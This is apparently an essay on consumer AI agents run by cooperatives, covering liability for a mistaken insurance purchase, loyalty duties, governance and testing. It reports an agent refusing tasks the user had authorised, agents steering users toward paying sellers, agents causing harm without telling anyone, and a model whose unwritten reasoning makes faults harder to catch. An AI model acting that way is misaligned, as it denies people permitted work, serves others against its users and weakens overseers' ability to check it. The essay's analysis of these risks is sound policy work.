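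The Inference Cooperative sets firm limits on the AI agents that help run it. According to the cooperative, each agent has its own key to a gateway, the program that passes requests to the models, and the gateway blocks any request that exceeds the agent's budget or calls a model outside its list. The agent that drafts social media posts may publish one only after the general manager has approved that exact draft. A person has full control of the server. A shopping agent could work the same way, with a payment system that blocks every purchase until the member has approved the specific purchase and its price.

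The cooperative controls stored data until an agent uses it. If an agent sends a member's driving record to six insurers to request quotes, the cooperative can delete its own copy but not theirs. Genasci Smith and colleagues also warn that an agent with access to many of a person's accounts can infer illness or money trouble that the person never mentioned.

Logs can show what an agent did with its access. Belshaw's *An AI (compute) cooperative* describes how co/core, the experiment in which people run models on one another's computers, keeps a signed public record of each job. The signature shows whether anyone has since altered the record. For an insurance purchase, the record would have to be private and also include the policy wording the agent read and the offers it rejected.

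### An agent buys the wrong policy

Suppose a member who delivers food at weekends asks for car insurance that covers her deliveries. The agent buys a $600 policy, overlooking a clause that excludes paid deliveries. Five months later she crashes while delivering a meal, and the insurer refuses to pay the $9,000 repair bill.

She finds out only because she crashed, and other members with the same policy still don't know. The insurer had no reason to question the sale, because an agent generally presents its user's credentials and so looks like the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry short-lived credentials that also identify the provider and state what the user has authorised. An insurer that checked them could refuse a sale outside those limits.

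The member can't recover her loss from the agent, which has no money and no legal personality. The developer probably released the model under a licence that excludes all warranties, and the host only ran the computation. That leaves the cooperative, whose liability would depend heavily on its terms of service.

Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in *Loyal Agent Evals*. All four sets of terms left users with most of the risk of relying on the answers, through warnings, disclaimers and caps on liability. Paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. If a cooperative copied those terms, the member might have to pay the whole $9,000, even though she was one of its owners.

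Under an act that nearly every American state has adopted, a person can sometimes cancel an automated purchase if she made an error and the other side's system gave her no chance to correct it. Greenwood treats allowing corrections as a duty that no contract can waive, and his tests check whether an agent offers a chance to confirm. But the rule suits mistakes that the buyer notices quickly, such as ordering two policies instead of one. It would do little for someone who confirmed the purchase and learned about the exclusion five months later.

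Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents take part. The cooperative's agent might ask a comparison site's agent for quotes and a cheaper model to summarise the wording, and either could drop the clause. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to tie every action of an AI to a responsible human, much as banks must identify their customers. The Inference Cooperative's separate accounts and keys are a small step towards this because they show how much each of its agents spent, but they can't identify an agent that belongs to someone else.

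Arbel and colleagues don't think human liability will be enough, because capable agents will sometimes do harm without telling anyone. They propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and only actions carrying its digital certificate would count as its own. The AIs would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to avoid doing harm that would cost it damages.

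An A-corp seems a poor fit for a cooperative. It would put another layer between members and decisions when few members supervise the managers they already have. An A-corp with $500 in its account also couldn't pay a $9,000 claim. Arbel and colleagues would hold human owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but one voter among 100,000 can prevent very little. A cooperative would probably do better to accept liability for its agents itself and buy insurance.

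### Sharing the loss

If the cooperative compensates the driver, its members pay. Split among 100,000 members, $9,000 is 9 cents each, including the driver. Split among 50, it is $180 each, or 18 months of dues at $10 a month. Members of an incorporated cooperative normally can't lose more than they have put in, so a very large claim would exhaust the cooperative's reserves but not its members' savings. A claim against the Inference Cooperative would presumably go to its sponsor, Metagov.

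Members can easily share losses that are rare and unrelated, but one model can make the same mistake for thousands of people. Suppose the agent overlooked the delivery clause for 5,000 members, and 200 of them crashed. Their claims would total $1.8 million, the entire annual surplus in the earlier budget for a cooperative of 100,000. A second model from a different developer could check each policy before purchase, making shared errors less likely. The cooperative would still need outside insurance.

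Customers of an investor-owned provider may also pay for its mistakes through higher prices, but its shareholders absorb part of the loss. A traditional cooperative has no such group.

As a customer, the driver can complain, claim under the terms or sue. As an owner, she can ask the board to change the model, propose a compensation rule or stand for election, but none of these steps would get her car repaired. If members voted on her claim after the crash, nearly all of them would know that they would be paying her.

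Members have more reason to be generous before anyone crashes, because any of them might need the compensation. If 20 of the 100,000 suffered such a loss each year, full compensation would cost each member $1.80 a year. The cooperative should therefore set its compensation rule in advance and require more than a simple majority to change it.

### A duty of loyalty on every provider

Instead of owning her provider, the driver could rely on a law requiring it to be loyal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example much like the $640 insurance policy, in which an agent buys an item for $450 instead of $425 because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

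Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will extend this duty to AI companies unprompted, because the law of agency requires the user to have direct control over whoever acts for her. They want Congress to impose it on both developers and the companies that offer agents to the public, starting with health care and finance. It would apply only to the task that the user had delegated, and would include four obligations:

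- disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners against their interests
- use the data only for the task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions

They argue that disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because the user can't see the options the agent rejected and may not be watching when it buys. The eBook experiment, in which "Sponsored" labels made little difference, supports this argument.

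Senator Mark Warner proposed a narrower version in June 2026. His AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft, would set up a registry of agent providers at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and forbid agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense.

Greenwood's approach doesn't need a new law. A provider would make promises in its contract, such as that no undisclosed payment will influence its agent's recommendations, and then test the agent against them. Some suppliers of legal software already accept duties like these, because lawyers could otherwise lose the confidentiality that protects their clients' files. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model can make such promises even if that developer won't, so a cooperative could do so now.

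Greenwood tested the idea on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, after giving it a contract that spelled out its duties. Another model judged that it had behaved properly in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. One common fault was that the agent was too cautious and refused tasks the user had authorised. The agent passed the only two consumer scenarios that tested whether a seller's payment affected its recommendation, but two cases are too few to show that a contract prevents steering.

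Greenwood did this work for a joint project of Stanford University and Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products. The project aims to make agents serve the consumer's best interests even when money is involved, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa sent people to the project's second workshop. Their involvement makes adoption more likely but gives companies that might earn commissions a say in what loyalty means. Consumer Reports has separately published a standard for AI in consumer finance that opposes manipulation and conflicts of interest, but it isn't law, so companies can ignore it.

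Even consumer advocates routinely disclaim a duty of loyalty to their users. Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports' user agreement rules out a fiduciary relationship with them.

The main objection to a legal duty is that it would be hard to enforce, and Genasci Smith and colleagues largely concede this. The buyer who overpaid $25 probably won't find out, and if she does, $25 won't pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. The FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned false marketing claims. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report incidents in which an agent acts without authority or causes financial damage. Reporting would help in cases like the uninsured delivery driver's, where the loss is obvious, but a company that steers users on purpose is unlikely to report itself.

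### Loyalty and ownership together

A legal duty owed to each user would protect a cooperative's minority from its majority. The majority can vote to pool commissions at the expense of the few members who buy, but the duty would forbid this regardless of the vote. It would also apply when few members vote.

Member ownership would make the duty of loyalty easier to enforce. An investor-owned provider can profit from a breach and holds most of the evidence, whereas a cooperative's members have less to gain from one and can require their managers to open the records. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that an assurance of loyalty could distinguish public-interest and nonprofit agents from others. That assurance would be more believable from a provider whose owners don't want it to earn commissions.

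The combination has drawbacks. Registration and incident reporting would be a much heavier burden for a cooperative of 50 members than for OpenAI. If the cooperative used a Chinese open-weight model, it would also bear most of the duty itself, since an American regulator would struggle to enforce anything against the developer. And the limit on using data would require members' consent before the cooperative could pool their records to look for steering, so it should ask for consent when they join.

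If lawmakers and organisers had to choose between the duty and cooperatives, the duty would reach far more people, because most users of AI assistants will never join a cooperative.

### Which bodies would oversee the agents

Cooperatives already have assemblies, boards and federations that could supervise their AI systems. Urrutia Oñate's *Trustworthy AI Governance in Cooperatives* (2026) develops this idea by drawing on Mondragón, a large group of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country. The technical, organisational, social and institutional parts of her framework connect checks on a model's accuracy and explanations to governance, member participation and regulation. She prefers existing bodies to new institutions or external auditors, and thinks trust comes from documentation, education and members' ability to contest decisions.

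In *Governing AI Proactively* (2025), Katzman also draws on Mondragón, as well as Detroit's food justice movement. Katzman wants communities to anticipate a system's effects and help design the rules for it. *Shared Code* (2025) applies similar thinking to companies that train leading models, and recommends holding them accountable at several levels of their technology and legal structure.

Using existing bodies requires little setup, and members already know how they work. But Mondragón's members work in the firms they own, while a subscriber to an assistant may never attend a meeting. An assembly that 2% of members attend could do little to supervise an agent. The board would also need an external auditor, which Urrutia Oñate would do without, to check what the manager tells it.

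Federations look more promising. Ten small cooperatives could share one testing team, whose members would depend less on any one manager. However, evidence for any of these arrangements is thin. *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos, 2025), which studies READ-COOP's handwriting software, notes how little research exists on cooperatives and AI.

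### What ownership can't change in a model

Ownership changes what the provider wants, but the model's behaviour depends largely on its training, and even the largest developers can't shape that behaviour reliably. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

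OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similarly disappointing result. Researchers gave one version of a model extra training on documents about AI systems behaving well, and another version extra training on documents about AI systems behaving badly. The two versions scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests. *AI Safety at the Frontier* adds that training a model on cases resembling a test can improve its score without improving its behaviour in separate audits, which makes the test less useful as a warning.

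More encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude worked on its own to find training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, without making the models less capable. If this kind of work becomes cheap, a cooperative could do some of it without hiring many specialists. But the results come from the benchmarks Claude was trying to improve, so the better behaviour may not carry over to other situations. A cooperative that trained its model to give honest advice on flights and insurance should test it on hotels and mortgages.

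Basic tests for steering are affordable. If a cooperative tests 20 kinds of purchase, each 100 times with a sponsor and 100 times without, it runs 4,000 tests. At 20,000 tokens a test and $1 per million tokens, the computing would cost $80, and staff would cost much more.

Such tests would catch a model that usually favours sponsors but could easily miss a rare mistake. If the model overlooks a delivery exclusion once in 1,000 policies, a run of 100 tests has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A large laboratory can run more tests and investigate strange results, while a small cooperative may only be able to switch models.

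An agent's written reasoning may not explain a mistake either. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes faults harder to catch by reading. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If a cooperative uses a model with open weights, an outside researcher can run the same model and examine its internals without the developer's permission. The cooperative would still need someone with the skill to do it, perhaps at a university.

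### A minimum design

Some of these risks call for rules that work even if the model is imperfect and few members vote.

| Rule | What it should require |
|---|---|
| Published instructions | The full text in use, the date of and reason for every change, and an automatic check that the running version matches |
| No commissions | A ban on payments from sellers, or a refund of each payment to the buyer |
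| Access to logs | A signed record for each member of what her agent read, rejected and did |
| Outside audit | An auditor who reports to the board, tests each new model and publishes the results |
| Complaints body | People independent of the manager who can read the relevant logs and award compensation |
| Right to leave | A copy of chats, preferences and routines that other assistants can read, followed by deletion |

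A ban on commissions is easier to audit than a rule requiring refunds, because any payment from a seller is a breach, while checking refunds means matching each payment to a purchase. The ban should also cover disguised payments, such as discounted software or computing from a company whose products the assistant recommends.

Logs create a privacy risk because they record what members buy and why. The cooperative could encrypt each log so that only the member can open it, and she could share it with the complaints body if something went wrong. The cooperative should keep the log for at least as long as the purchase matters. A 30-day limit would have erased the evidence long before the delivery driver crashed.

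The complaints body matters most for losses too small to take to court. A member could recover $40 there without hiring a lawyer, and the body could notice when several complaints concerned the same clause. After the driver's complaint, it could ask the cooperative to warn everyone whose agent had bought the same policy, before any of them crashed.

The Inference Cooperative tells members that they can leave at any time and that their data stays theirs. For someone who has spent a year building routines around an assistant, that promise is much more useful if another assistant can use their exported data.

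These rules cost each member more in a small cooperative. If an audit cost $100,000 a year, 100,000 members would pay $1 each, but 50 members would pay $2,000 each. A small cooperative could still publish its agents' instructions, refuse commissions, keep logs and let members take their data with them. Until it could share an auditor and afford liability insurance, its agents could compare policies and leave the purchase to the member.
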